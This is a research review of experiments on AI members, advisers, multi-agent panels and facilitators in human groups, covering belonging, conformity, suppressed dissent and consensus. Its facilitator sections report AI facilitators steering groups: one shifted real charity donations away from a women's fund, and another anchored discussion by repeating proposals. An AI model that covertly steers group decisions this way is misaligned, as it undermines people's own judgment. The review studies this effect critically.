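The rescue experiment's main finding is that students were less responsive in teams with an AI. They averaged 0.065 on responsivity, compared with 0.098 in all-human teams, and 0.068 on social impact, compared with 0.099. Both scores were about a third lower, although the students' messages were as new and as concise as those in all-human teams. The students seem to have contributed similar material but built less on one another's contributions.

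Students with an AI also reported feeling less valued, accepted and connected. Their belonging scores averaged 4.58, compared with 5.27 in all-human teams, a difference right at the study's threshold for statistical significance. They also gave lower ratings for status, or how equally the team shared voice and influence, and that difference was significant. But a low status rating may accurately describe a team in which the AI talked most, and it doesn't show that either student had lost standing with the other.

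The experiment added an AI and removed a person at the same time, which seriously confounds the comparison. Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, notes that having fewer people changes a group's dynamics on its own, and that scoring each student separately doesn't remove the difference. Belonging seems especially vulnerable to this confound, because a student with only one human teammate has fewer people to feel connected to, whether or not an AI takes the third place.

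The 2025 experiment provides a partial check, because its teams with an AI also had one fewer human. Students in those teams scored slightly higher on responsivity and social impact than students in teams without an AI, but neither difference was significant. Having one fewer human therefore doesn't always lower these scores. This also counts against the rescue result, because the 2025 experiment had more than twice as many teams and didn't find the drop. The task, the model and the AI's persona all changed between the two experiments, and any of them could explain the discrepancy. So could a difference in how the researchers handled the AI's messages when they calculated the students' scores.

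A better experiment would compare groups of three people and an AI with groups of three people and groups of four people. If people responded to one another less in the groups with an AI than in either kind of all-human group, neither the number of people nor the size of the group could explain the difference.

Graffius also points out that the researchers never deliberately varied how much the AI talked. Across the 16 teams, students felt less valued where the AI took up more of the conversation, with a correlation of −0.52. With so few teams, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about −0.8. It's also unclear which caused which, since an AI may talk more when two students have little to say to each other.

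The scores can also mislead, because they measure similarity of meaning. If one student suggests taking the compass and another replies that a compass is useless on the moon, the reply counts as a response because it resembles the suggestion, even though it rejects the idea. A reply of "sounds great" accepts the idea but hardly resembles it. Lower responsivity could therefore mean that students ignored one another, or that they agreed in fewer words.

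Choi and Nixon (2026), in *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction*, propose a way to separate having a chance to speak from having one's ideas taken up. They count explicit endorsements such as "sounds great" separately. For everything else, they subtract the similarity that arises just because everyone is discussing the same problem:

$$\text{uptake} = \text{similarity to the next few replies} - \text{similarity to messages elsewhere in the chat}$$

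If the engineer's comment has a similarity of 0.40 to the replies that follow and 0.35 to random messages from elsewhere in the chat, its uptake is 0.05. This is a better measure of whether a group used an idea, but it still counts a detailed rebuttal as uptake.

### Whether the effect lasts

In the rescue experiment, the researchers checked whether the gap between teams with and without an AI changed around the moment when students learned of the climber's recklessness. It did not, and they concluded that the social harm was immediate. But 33 teams are too few to rule out a moderate change, and an 18-minute session is too short to show what happens once people get used to an AI.

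*Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 17 student teams through five weekly sessions with the same AI, which the software limited to about 30% of the messages. In nine teams the AI challenged quick agreement, and in eight it encouraged quiet members and acknowledged contributions that others had overlooked. Students rated the encouraging AI less helpful than the challenging one in every session the researchers analysed, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". Yet the teams with the encouraging AI rated their own collaboration lower than the other teams did at the start and higher at the end.

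The encouraging AI may have gradually had its intended effect, or the students may have bonded over a shared annoyance with their AI, since the teams that found it least helpful improved the most. The researchers also revised both AIs after the first session, which makes the change over time harder to interpret. And because every team had an AI, the experiment can't show whether the social cost found in the rescue experiment fades. It does show that first impressions of an AI member are a poor guide to how a team will feel about its own work a month later.

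Students used fewer words of agreement when replying to the AI than when replying to each other. They might have felt freer to contradict it, or they might have dropped the courtesies that people use with colleagues, since their replies to the AI contained less social language in general. We can't tell which explanation is right by counting words of agreement.

### Borrowing the AI's words

People also pick up an AI's language and then use it with one another. This is hard to show, because people working on the same task use many of the same words anyway. Two employees handling a complaint about a late parcel will both say "refund", whether or not their software used the word. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, therefore counted only the reuse of words specific to the AI, beyond what the shared task would produce.

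In their first randomised experiment, people answered customer complaints with the help of ChatGPT, using either a version instructed to be empathic or a formal one. Each person then discussed the work face to face with a human interviewer, without the AI. Their language still showed traces of the version they had used.

In the second experiment, which was closer to a committee, teams of three or four solved a complex problem with a voice assistant. The researchers varied how helpful the assistant was and how human it sounded. They recorded which topics the teams discussed and when, surveyed members about their shared understanding of the task, and treated pronouns such as "we" as one sign of cohesion. The assistant influenced the teams' vocabulary, attention and sense of being a group, even when its abilities were limited and even when people said they didn't trust it.

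An AI can have this kind of influence even when nobody defers to it. If it keeps describing the hiring panel's vacancy as a job for someone with client experience, the panel may spend the meeting comparing A and B on client experience, even if everyone dismisses the AI's ranking. Facts that don't fit the description may then never come up. That would be steering if it changed the choice, but Riedl and colleagues show only a shift in words and attention, and it is an inference that the decision changes too. A shared vocabulary also doesn't show that anyone is holding back, since the recruiter can use the AI's terms to argue for A.

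### Teammates whom nobody recognised as AI

Some of these effects might depend on people knowing that a teammate is an AI. In the 2025 survival experiment, students often identified the AI from its flat tone and long messages, and then began to treat it as a secretary. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) put 905 people into three-person chats, some of which included one or two AIs, without telling anyone that AIs might be present. The people and the AIs all appeared as Kevin, Stuart or Bob. The groups had ten minutes to rank survival items, discuss a dilemma about a self-driving car or write something creative.

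Each AI was either supportive (encouraging people and building consensus) or contrarian (questioning and disagreeing). Contrarian AIs lowered the quality of the discussion, as judged by outside raters. They also lowered psychological safety, which is the belief that one can take risks in a group, such as voicing a doubt, without being punished. Supportive AIs improved the discussion and left psychological safety unchanged. Participants were poor at telling which teammates were AIs, and these effects remained after the researchers allowed for differences in that ability.

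So an AI's manner can affect a group even if nobody has an opinion about working with an AI. A person who behaved the same way might well have had the same effect. The experiment is only partly about what people say to each other, because 266 of the 905 participants were the only human in their group.

Lower psychological safety makes people more likely to suppress dissent, but it doesn't measure how much they suppress. A contrarian AI might make some people less comfortable and still lead them to disagree aloud more often, because it breaks the group's unanimity. Asch's subjects found it easier to resist the majority when someone else had broken the group's unanimity.

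The researchers also excluded 67 people who sent fewer than five messages and kept them very short. This is a reasonable way to remove participants who weren't paying attention, but it may also have removed people who went quiet because of their teammates, whom a study of silence would need to include.

### Dissent that nobody voices

None of these results establishes that an AI member makes people hide their disagreement. Fewer messages, weaker responses and lower psychological safety could occur in a group whose members hide their disagreement, but also in one whose members agree. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need each person's private answers from before and after the discussion.

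Suppose the hiring panel chooses B. The recruiter's private answers and public statements could then fit together in several ways.

| Private answer before | In the meeting | Private answer after | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Argues for A | A | Open dissent |
| A | Says nothing, or agrees to B | A | Suppressed dissent |
| A | Says nothing, or agrees to B | B | A change of mind |
| B | Says nothing, or agrees to B | B | Agreement throughout |

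The meeting log could be identical in the last three cases. The recruiter's private answer before the meeting would distinguish the last case from the other two, but only their answer afterwards would show whether they changed their mind or kept quiet.

Researchers could collect most of this with designs they already use. Yan's participants did their task alone, discussed it and then did it alone again. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) describes the same sequence for groups of two people and an undisclosed AI that discussed a moral dilemma. Researchers would also have to compare each person's final private answer with what that person had argued in the chat. In the 2025 survival experiment, every student submitted an answer individually at the end, but the researchers asked for the team's ranking and would have needed the student's own as well.

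Whether an AI appears to increase or reduce suppressed dissent can also depend on how researchers count it. Suppose that among 100 people in all-human groups, 30 privately disagree with their group's decision and 12 of those never say so. Among 100 people in groups with an AI, 15 disagree and 9 never say so. With an AI, the share of all people who suppress dissent is lower (9% rather than 12%), but the share of dissenters who do so is higher (60% rather than 40%). In this example, the AI has persuaded many people, or at least got them to defer, and the remaining dissenters are more likely to stay silent. Researchers should report both figures, because the people who still disagree after hearing the AI may differ from those who disagree in an all-human group. They may be more stubborn, for instance, or less sure how to answer the AI's arguments.

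Deutsch and Gerard's subjects conformed less when they wrote down an answer beforehand, so an experiment should include some groups that give private answers only at the end. People must also trust that their colleagues will never see those answers. This trust is harder to establish in a workplace than among strangers online, particularly among junior members who disagree with a senior one.

Studies need all-human groups for comparison, because people hide disagreement even when no AI is present. Varying which side the AI takes would also help. If dissenters hold back more only when the AI agrees with the majority, the cause is probably the extra voice against them. If they hold back more whichever side it takes, the cause is more likely to be its presence or how much it talks, and limiting its share of the messages would be a sensible remedy to test.

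## Experiments with several AIs in or around one group

Most of the experiments so far put a single AI in or beside the group. A committee could instead consult several AIs, or seat several as members, hoping that one will catch another's mistakes. But if the AIs tend to give the same answer, they may outnumber the people while adding little to what one AI could have told them.

### A naming game with up to 18 AIs

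In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the share of AIs in groups of 24 players. Everyone saw the same abstract shape for 40 rounds. In each round, software paired the players at random, and each player wrote a sentence describing the shape. Partners then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. People earned more money for higher scores. They knew that a partner might be an AI, but not how many AIs were playing. The AIs all ran on the same language model, a version of Qwen.

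The researchers measured agreement as the average similarity between all the players' final descriptions, where identical sentences score 1.

| AI share | People | AIs | Agreement | Change from people only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.695 | – |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.751 | +8.0% |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.534 | −23.1% |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.594 | −14.5% |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.725 | +4.3% |

The groups with the fewest and the most AIs agreed about equally well, but on different things. Players settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit" when there were three AIs, and on "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" when there were 18. In every group with eight or more AIs, people moved further towards the AIs' opening descriptions than the AIs moved towards the people's.

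Part of the dip and recovery comes from the changing mix of pairs. If the people and the AIs had each settled on their own description and ignored the other's, agreement would have been lowest in the groups with the largest share of human–AI pairs. These make up 23% of all possible pairs with three AIs, 46% with eight, 52% with 12 and 39% with 18. With 18 AIs, 55% of the pairs consist of two AIs, so the score of 0.725 largely measures how well the AIs agreed with one another. The mix of pairs isn't the whole explanation, because people also moved towards the AIs, but it makes the recovery less surprising.

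### How the AIs' wording spread

Before anyone had seen a partner's sentence, the AIs' descriptions were already much more alike than people's. The AIs also changed their wording less from round to round, while people borrowed more from their partners in the first 20 rounds. A person who met several AIs in a row would therefore have read much the same sentence each time, and it would have seemed that several partners had confirmed it.

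People resisted the AIs' descriptions at first. After the game, they looked back at nine of their exchanges, guessed whether each partner was an AI and rated how willing they were to adopt the partner's description. They were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, when they thought the partner was an AI, and more willing when the description was close to the group's average. In the group with 18 AIs, people had become more willing to adopt a description when they thought it came from an AI, even though they agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three AIs did.

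Chen and colleagues conclude that pressure to conform overcame people's resistance. But the game paid players to match, so someone who disliked "triangle" may have written it just for the money. The reversal is also based on six people's answers.

The researchers then changed the AIs' behaviour while keeping their share at one third. When they told the AIs to stick to their own wording, agreement fell by a further 9.6%, and the AIs' influence on the ideas in the final descriptions, relative to their influence on the words, more than doubled. When they told the AIs to imitate their partners, agreement did not change significantly, and this relative influence fell by 43%. Using a smaller, weaker version of the model brought agreement back up to 0.725. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model's inconsistent wording, which gave people no stable wording to move towards, so they converged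 among themselves.

Judging by the participant numbers, each of these figures appears to come from a single group, for a total of eight groups and 127 people. Small p-values don't make up for having so few groups, because players in the same group influence one another and so aren't separate observations. A second group with eight AIs might have found a catchy description early and agreed well. The three-stage pattern is therefore a hypothesis to test with more groups, and a committee couldn't use the percentages at which it changes as thresholds.

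A naming game also differs from a committee decision because there was no correct description, players couldn't give reasons, and the group never had to choose anything. The experiment is more informative about how a group comes to describe a question than about how it answers one. The shares of AIs in the game are also hard to apply to a committee. One AI on a panel with three people makes up a quarter of the group but has no other AIs to echo it, while even the lowest share in the game meant three AIs.

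### When people gain by differing from the AIs

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports an experiment with 24 groups of people and AIs, eight groups at each of three proportions of AIs. The 20 players in a group repeatedly chose between two roads, and the goal was to take the emptier one. Each day they were told which road had been less crowded and warned that others might switch to it. In groups with 15 AIs, all the AIs chose the same road in 80% of rounds, without communicating. The five people learned to take the other road and did so 91% of the time. Their trips averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the AIs.

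AIs built on the same model acted as a bloc here too, but people moved away from it because the games rewarded choosing differently. Neither game rewarded being right, whereas a committee's task usually does. The bloc also depended on the model and its settings. When Ezaki and colleagues let their main model reason before choosing, all-AI groups no longer settled on one road, though groups using a newer model did.

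People had little idea how many AIs they were playing with. Their average estimates were 63%, 67% and 69% when the true shares were 25%, 50% and 75%. A committee member who doesn't know how many participants in an online discussion are AIs can't correct for the AIs' similarity to each other.

A second AI doesn't necessarily double the effect of the first. In Yan and colleagues' three-member chats with undisclosed AIs, psychological safety was 0.67 standard deviations lower with one contrarian AI than in all-human groups, and 0.88 lower with two. The difference between the two figures is well within the margin of error, and the second AI also replaced a person.

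### Advice from panels of AIs

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested panels of one, three and five AI advisers on 348 people, who each worked alone. Each participant judged 50 cases on one of three questions: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want to meet a partner again. For each case, they gave an initial answer, read each AI's advice in turn and then gave a final answer. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right in exactly 35 of the 50 cases, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

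Three advisers were better than one on two of the tasks, raising accuracy from 70.6% to 73.7% on income and from about 64% to 68% on dating. Panel size made no significant difference to accuracy on reoffending, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. Five independent advisers of this quality would reach 84% accuracy by majority vote, but these advisers had all learned from the same 500 cases, so their errors probably overlapped. People also didn't always follow the majority.

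How people used the advice depended heavily on whether the panel members agreed with each other. The table covers panels of three, in cases where the person's first answer differed from the majority's.

| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Majority right: person switched to it** | | | |
| All three AIs agreed | 90% | 54% | 59% |
| One AI dissented | 46% | 31% | 37% |
| **Majority wrong: person kept the right answer** | | | |
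| All three AIs agreed | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| One AI dissented | 60% | 75% | 65% |

Unanimity raised over-reliance and reduced under-reliance. Some of that extra trust is reasonable. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, they are right 93% of the time when they all agree, but a two-to-one majority is right only 70% of the time. The extra trust is misplaced when the advisers all make the same mistake.

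In panels of five, a single dissenting AI also reduced the pressure to conform. The share of people who switched to the majority's answer fell from 67% to 38% on reoffending and from 65% to 42% on dating. The drop on income, from 88% to 74%, was not significant. But less conformity did not always mean better decisions. On reoffending, people who initially disagreed with the majority ended up right 67% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 37% if one AI dissented.

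When panels split three to two, advice did not improve people's accuracy on any task. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion and information overload. A simpler explanation is that such a split provides little information, because a three-to-two majority is no better evidence than one adviser alone if the advisers' errors are independent. The researchers also didn't control which cases produced agreement, and cases on which all the AIs agree may differ in other ways from those on which they split.

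Giving the AIs human faces, names and a conversational style had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance; agreement among the advisers mattered more.

### Disagreement that people can see

In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) controlled how much AI agents disagreed with each participant. Each of the 127 participants discussed one factual claim and one question of values in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents. For some participants, all three agents opposed their view throughout. For others, one agent opposed it and two supported it. In a third version, the two supporters changed sides one after the other during the chat.

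On factual claims, unanimous opposition changed people's opinions fastest and raised their confidence early. A lone opponent changed opinions least. When the supporters gradually changed sides, people's confidence rose later, but it ended higher than it did with a lone opponent. Effects on questions of values were smaller and less consistent. Lee and Lee attribute the results to the pattern of agreement, regardless of what the agents said, but three opponents can also raise more objections than one. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need one agent to give all the arguments that three agents gave elsewhere.

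Some participants dismissed the agents that supported them as "yes-men" and trusted the dissenter more. Others grew suspicious when an agent changed sides without explanation. Visible disagreement therefore helps only if people can tell why the AIs disagree. When a designer has told AIs whether to agree or disagree, their disagreement provides no more independent evidence than their agreement.

An earlier experiment, *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), found that several agents shifted people's opinions on social issues more than a single agent did. People also felt more pressure to fit in, especially when the agents disagreed with them. This suggests that a group of AIs can exert normative influence.

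All three experiments tested one person at a time. In a committee, a dissenting AI might give a doubtful member the support that a truthful partner gave Asch's subjects, or the majority might dismiss both.

### How many votes several AIs are worth

Suppose three people who are each right 70% of the time vote with two AIs that are each right 80% of the time. If all their errors are independent, the majority is right 88.7% of the time. If the two AIs always give the same answer, the majority is right 84.7% of the time, and the group would do equally well with one AI that also breaks ties. With four AIs, the majority is right 93.7% of the time if all errors are independent. If the four AIs always agree, they can always outvote the people, and the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single AI.

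AIs may give the same answer because they come from similar models, or because they have seen one another's answers. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested the effect of seeing others' answers by showing 12 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models seven supposed participants who all gave the same wrong answer. The models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3% of the time when the participants had no labels, and 17.4% of the time when they were labelled as AI assistants. The rate was 11.8% when they were labelled as humans, which did not differ significantly from the rate without labels.

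An increase of four percentage points is modest, and it may not apply to models that reason before they answer. When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, the baseline fell to 6.7%, and labelling the participants as AIs or humans no longer made a significant difference. Still, the result means that AIs answering in turn don't vote fully independently. A dissenting AI may also reduce conformity less among other AIs than among people. When the models answered without reasoning and the wrong majority came from their own group, adding one correct participant from that group barely changed conformity, which was 16.4% compared with 16.7%.

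AIs can also be influenced by people's answers. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) told four models that nine others had all given the same answer to a yes-or-no question about a passage. When that answer was wrong, the models gave it 36.5% of the time if it was attributed to human experts and 16.0% if it was attributed to other language models, compared with about 11% when they were told nothing about others' answers. "Friends" had about as much influence as other language models, so the expert label mattered more than whether the source was human. If a senior doctor gives a diagnosis before the AI does, the AI's agreement may partly repeat the doctor's opinion.

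Researchers disagree about what to call this behaviour. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) argues that models conform for normative as well as informational reasons, while *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) holds that social pressure has no meaningful equivalent in a language model. The distinction doesn't matter for counting votes, because a copied answer adds no evidence.

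Soffer and colleagues recommend collecting each AI's answer before it sees anyone else's. This prevents copying, but it doesn't prevent the similarity that comes from a shared model. That similarity was already present in the first round of Chen's game. Lee and Lee suggest showing people whether the AIs use the same sources and requiring new evidence before an AI changes its answer to match the others.

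A committee can also test its AIs on past cases to see how often they are wrong together. If two AIs are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in about 4% of cases. If both are instead wrong in 15% of cases, the second AI is right in only a quarter of the cases where the first is wrong, and the committee should not count their agreement as two independent votes.

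## Experiments with an AI that runs the discussion

A committee that doesn't want an AI's opinion can still have it run the meeting. Members then have no AI answer to defer to, but the AI could change the decision through what it summarises, whom it prompts and when it questions an agreement. In one experiment from 2026, an AI facilitator helped groups find the right answer much more often. In another, AI facilitators changed how much real money went to each charity but didn't significantly increase agreement.

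### A facilitator that didn't know the answer

In the faculty-hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, 138 groups of three chose among candidates A, B and C. Each candidate had ten ratings of "average", "good" or "exceptional", and the right choice was the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings. All three members saw the same four ratings for each candidate, and each member also saw two that the others did not.

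| Exceptional ratings | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen by everyone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Held by member 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Held by member 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Held by member 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each member therefore began with a different favourite. If each reported only that favourite's strengths, the group would see a three-way tie. Member 3, who prefers C, has the rating that breaks the tie in A's favour.

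Groups discussed the candidates in a text chat for at least five minutes, and then members voted separately. Each earned a $1.50 bonus if all three chose A. In a third of the groups, a facilitator built on GPT-5 wrote to everyone. In another third, each member had their own facilitator, whose messages nobody else saw. The rest had no facilitator.

The software checked the chat for new messages every ten seconds. When it found one, the model scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how much each would help at that moment.

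| Intervention | Reasons for a higher score | Reasons for a lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Several topics at once, or repeated points | A recent summary |
| Nudge to a member | Silence for 8–10 messages, or only vague contributions | Everyone contributing facts |
| Counterargument | Quick agreement without objections | Disagreement already under way |

The model wrote the intervention with the highest score, but only if that score was above 70. For example, scores of 55, 40 and 82 would lead it to write a counterargument. If someone posted while the model was working, the software discarded the draft and started again.

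Groups unanimously chose candidate A in 32.6% of cases without a facilitator and in 56.5% of cases with either kind of facilitator. The paper's odds ratios for unanimity also imply how many groups agreed on the wrong candidate.

| Groups, out of 46 | No facilitator | Private messages | Messages to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 8 | 11 | 12 |
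| Not unanimous | 23 | 9 | 8 |

### Whether more agreement is good

The facilitators mainly helped groups agree. Unanimous groups were right 65% of the time without a facilitator, 70% with private facilitators and 68% with a shared one. Members of facilitated groups also sent nearly 60% more messages agreeing on a candidate, after allowing for how much they talked.

The evidence that facilitated groups pooled more facts is weaker. Of the six privately held ratings for A, groups mentioned an average of 1.7 without a facilitator, 1.9 with private facilitators and 2.3 with a shared one. Only the increase with a shared facilitator was significant. Private facilitators roughly halved how often groups repeated facts that everyone already knew. Some facilitated groups also chose A without having the facts to justify it. In 11 facilitated groups, no member could have seen from the available ratings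 that A was strictly the best, yet six of these groups chose A unanimously. Without a facilitator, one of eight such groups did.

Scoring a group as correct only if it was unanimous favours an AI that promotes agreement. If half of the groups that split had a majority for A, scoring by majority would shrink the facilitators' advantage from 24 percentage points to about eight.

Agreement also does harm when the group is wrong, because a dean who receives a 3–0 vote for B, rather than a 2–1 vote, has no sign that anyone saw a problem. The share of groups that were unanimously wrong rose from 17% to about 25%, though this difference could easily be due to chance. We also can't tell how many members were persuaded, because the bonus gave doubters a reason to vote with their colleagues even in private.

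### More facts without better decisions

Alsobay's team had tested a simpler facilitator on 281 groups of five, who chose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each member's own facts favoured the same wrong city. In some groups, GPT-4o was the facilitator and posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. Other groups had a sixth participant as facilitator, a single written reminder to share information, or no help. Neither the AI nor the human facilitator had any information about the cities.

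Groups with the AI mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than unaided groups. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of groups with the AI, compared with 39% of unaided groups. One likely reason is that the AI addressed particular members in 68% of its messages, while human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs. Yet 23% of groups with the AI chose the right city, compared with 31% of unaided groups and 30% of those with a human facilitator. None of these differences was significant.

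Missing facts explain only part of the failure. If groups had counted the good and bad points they mentioned and picked the city with the best balance, 63% of the AI's groups would have been right. Their choices depended more on what they had heard about the wrong favourite than on what they had heard about the best city.

Córdova's facilitator may have done better because it raised counterarguments and intervened when the conversation seemed to need it. It also ran on a newer model. But its groups had an easier starting point, since one member already favoured the right candidate, and Schulz-Hardt's experiments had shown how much such disagreement helps. In Alsobay's experiment, all members reported the same group decision in 254 of the 281 groups, so a facilitator that helped people agree would have had little to add. An experiment that gave both facilitators the same task could separate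 these explanations.

### Dividing money between charities

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind study of a decision with no right answer. Its 879 participants (846 people, some of whom took part twice) worked in groups of three to divide $7,200 among nine charities. Each group completed three rounds, with three charities in each. Members divided the money privately, discussed it for five minutes and then divided it privately again. The more closely a group agreed, the more its choices counted towards the real donations.

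The first study compared AI models from three companies in 68 groups. The second used only Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each of its 225 groups went through three conditions once. In one, an AI facilitator summarised views. In another, the facilitator looked for specific problems, such as uneven participation or agreement without reasons. In the third, people talked without an AI.

Agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 8.5 points with the summarising facilitator, 7.1 with the problem-spotting one and 7.1 with none. These differences were not significant. The median group without an AI finished in complete agreement, so there was little room for improvement.

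### How the researchers detected steering

A facilitator could change how a group divides the money without changing how closely its members agree. Parisi and colleagues therefore compared each charity's average final share with and without a facilitator. Every group saw all nine charities, so each charity came up in about 75 groups under each condition. The order of conditions was random, so a difference too large to be chance should be due to the facilitator.

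The Global Fund for Women, which supports women-led organisations, received 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting facilitator and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. The average charity received a third of the money in its round, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of that share.

This analysis was exploratory, because the researchers had planned the study to test agreement. Comparing nine charities under two facilitators makes 18 comparisons, and about one would look significant at the 5% level even if the facilitators had no effect. The result for the women's fund (p < 0.001) was strong enough to remain significant under a strict correction for the number of comparisons. But if the test counted the three members of a group as separate observations, it overstated the evidence. A new experiment with this charity specified in advance would be more convincing.

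The researchers suspect that facilitators gave unusual proposals extra weight by repeating them. In one discussion from the first study, a member suggested 40% for each of two animal charities and 20% for an orphans' charity. Another preferred 50% for each animal charity and nothing for the orphans' charity, but was willing to change. The facilitator restated both proposals. When the first member also accepted the 50–50 split, the facilitator asked whether the group would be comfortable with it, and invited someone to argue for giving the orphans' charity a small share. An AI could anchor a group in this way by drawing attention to a number that a person had suggested.

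But repetition alone doesn't explain why one charity, the women's fund, consistently lost money. If unusual proposals were high as often as low, repeating them would push groups in both directions and the average would barely move. Either people's unusual proposals for it were mostly low, or the AI treated the fund differently in some other way. The researchers based their explanation on transcripts. To test it, they would need to vary how often the AI repeated proposals.

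### Feeling included

Most participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made sure everyone was heard. But participants' message counts were about as unequal as before. People sent a total of 14 messages per discussion instead of 15. The summarising facilitator wrote 186 words on average, more than the three people combined (128).

Parisi's team calls this an "illusion of inclusion", but the evidence that people felt included is limited, since it comes from participants' own explanations of why they preferred a facilitator. When everyone rated how far they "felt heard and understood", the average was 4.5 out of 5 without an AI and 4.4 with either facilitator. The feeling could also be accurate, because a quiet person whose one suggestion appears in the summary may gain influence without sending another message. Choi and Nixon's measure of uptake could help test this.

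### An AI that drafts the group's statement

An earlier Google DeepMind system, named the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, went further and wrote the text that the group voted on. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes testing it with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of about five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

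Each member wrote an opinion privately, and members never talked to each other. A language model drafted many possible group statements from the opinions. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system counted these predicted rankings as votes. Members then ranked the leading drafts and criticised the winner, and the system revised it.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were trained and paid for success, but they were not professionals. In one experiment, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not increase when people only read each other's opinions.

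The statements represented minority views fairly by the researchers' measure. Minorities made up 29% of group members on average, and their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in those written after the criticism. People's own opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in about 30% of discussions, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

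Tessler and colleagues also checked whether the AI steered people's opinions. In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, support for easier asylum rules rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Groups whose statements leaned one way were not significantly more likely to move that way, which the researchers took as evidence against bias in the AI. This test is weaker than the charity study's because no groups discussed the same questions without the AI.

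Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, objected in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that people working alone with a machine aren't deliberating. He argued that disagreeing face to face builds understanding and respect, which the study didn't measure. He also warned that people who see the AI as neutral may examine its statements less critically and so turn it into a "consensus machine". Palomo Hernández (2025) similarly argued in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the design overvalues agreement and reduces people to producing and rating opinions.

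In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) cite Sætra and concede that private mediation may fail to build trust and empathy, but add that it frees people from the pressure to say what others want to hear. They argue that common ground doesn't require full agreement, since a statement can record where a group disagrees, and people remain free to reject it. They also raise their own concern that members could misstate their opinions to pull the statement towards their side.

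This reply shows that the machine could report disagreement, but not that it usually would. It selects the statement it predicts members will rank highest, so it would choose an accurate account of a dispute only if it predicted that members would prefer that account to a more agreeable one.

### Why the results differ

Unlike the charity task, the hiring task had a right answer. A summary that reminds a hiring panel of candidate A's fourth exceptional rating gives the panel a reason to choose A. The charity groups all had the same information, so no missing fact could show that one division of the money was best.

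How much people already agreed seems to matter too.

| | Córdova and colleagues | Alsobay | Parisi and colleagues | Habermas Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Members' starting views | Three different favourites | Facts favoured the same wrong option | Mostly similar | Often divided |
| Agreement with the AI | Rose | Near-unanimous with or without it | No significant change | Rose |
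| Decision or opinions | More often right | No significant change | Some shares moved | Moved more often to the majority |

Agreement rose in the two experiments whose groups began divided, whether or not the task had a right answer. Having a right answer wasn't enough to improve decisions in Alsobay's groups, but it lets researchers judge whether a change is an improvement. Córdova's facilitator also steered groups, and we can call its large effect helpful because A was the right choice. The women's fund decision had no right answer, so nobody can say whether the fund deserved 5.5 points more or less.

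Many committee decisions depend on both facts and preferences. A real hiring panel needs to know how well each candidate teaches, but it must also decide how much weight to give teaching. Córdova's scoring rule set that weight in advance. A facilitator that improves the exchange of facts could still influence how a real panel weighs them.

### What withholding the answer protects

Without the ratings, the AI had no initial favourite to promote, and members had no expert recommendation to copy. Córdova's team notes that the same design could suit organisations that don't want to give an AI confidential files.

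But the AI soon obtained much of the information the researchers had withheld, because it read the chat. Its instructions required it to list each candidate's exceptional ratings in its summaries, so anyone who knew the scoring rule could see who was ahead. Its counterarguments named a rival candidate and gave reasons to prefer that person. The shared facilitator also had information about which member held which kinds of rating, though not the ratings themselves, so it could ask the right member about teaching or funding. An AI in an ordinary meeting might not have this information.

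Withholding the answer also does not remove opinions that a model acquired in training. An AI that has never seen the candidates' files may still favour publications over teaching, and this could affect which points it repeats. The charity experiment had no right answer to withhold. In its second study, the researchers told both facilitators not to suggest allocations or take sides, but the shares still changed.

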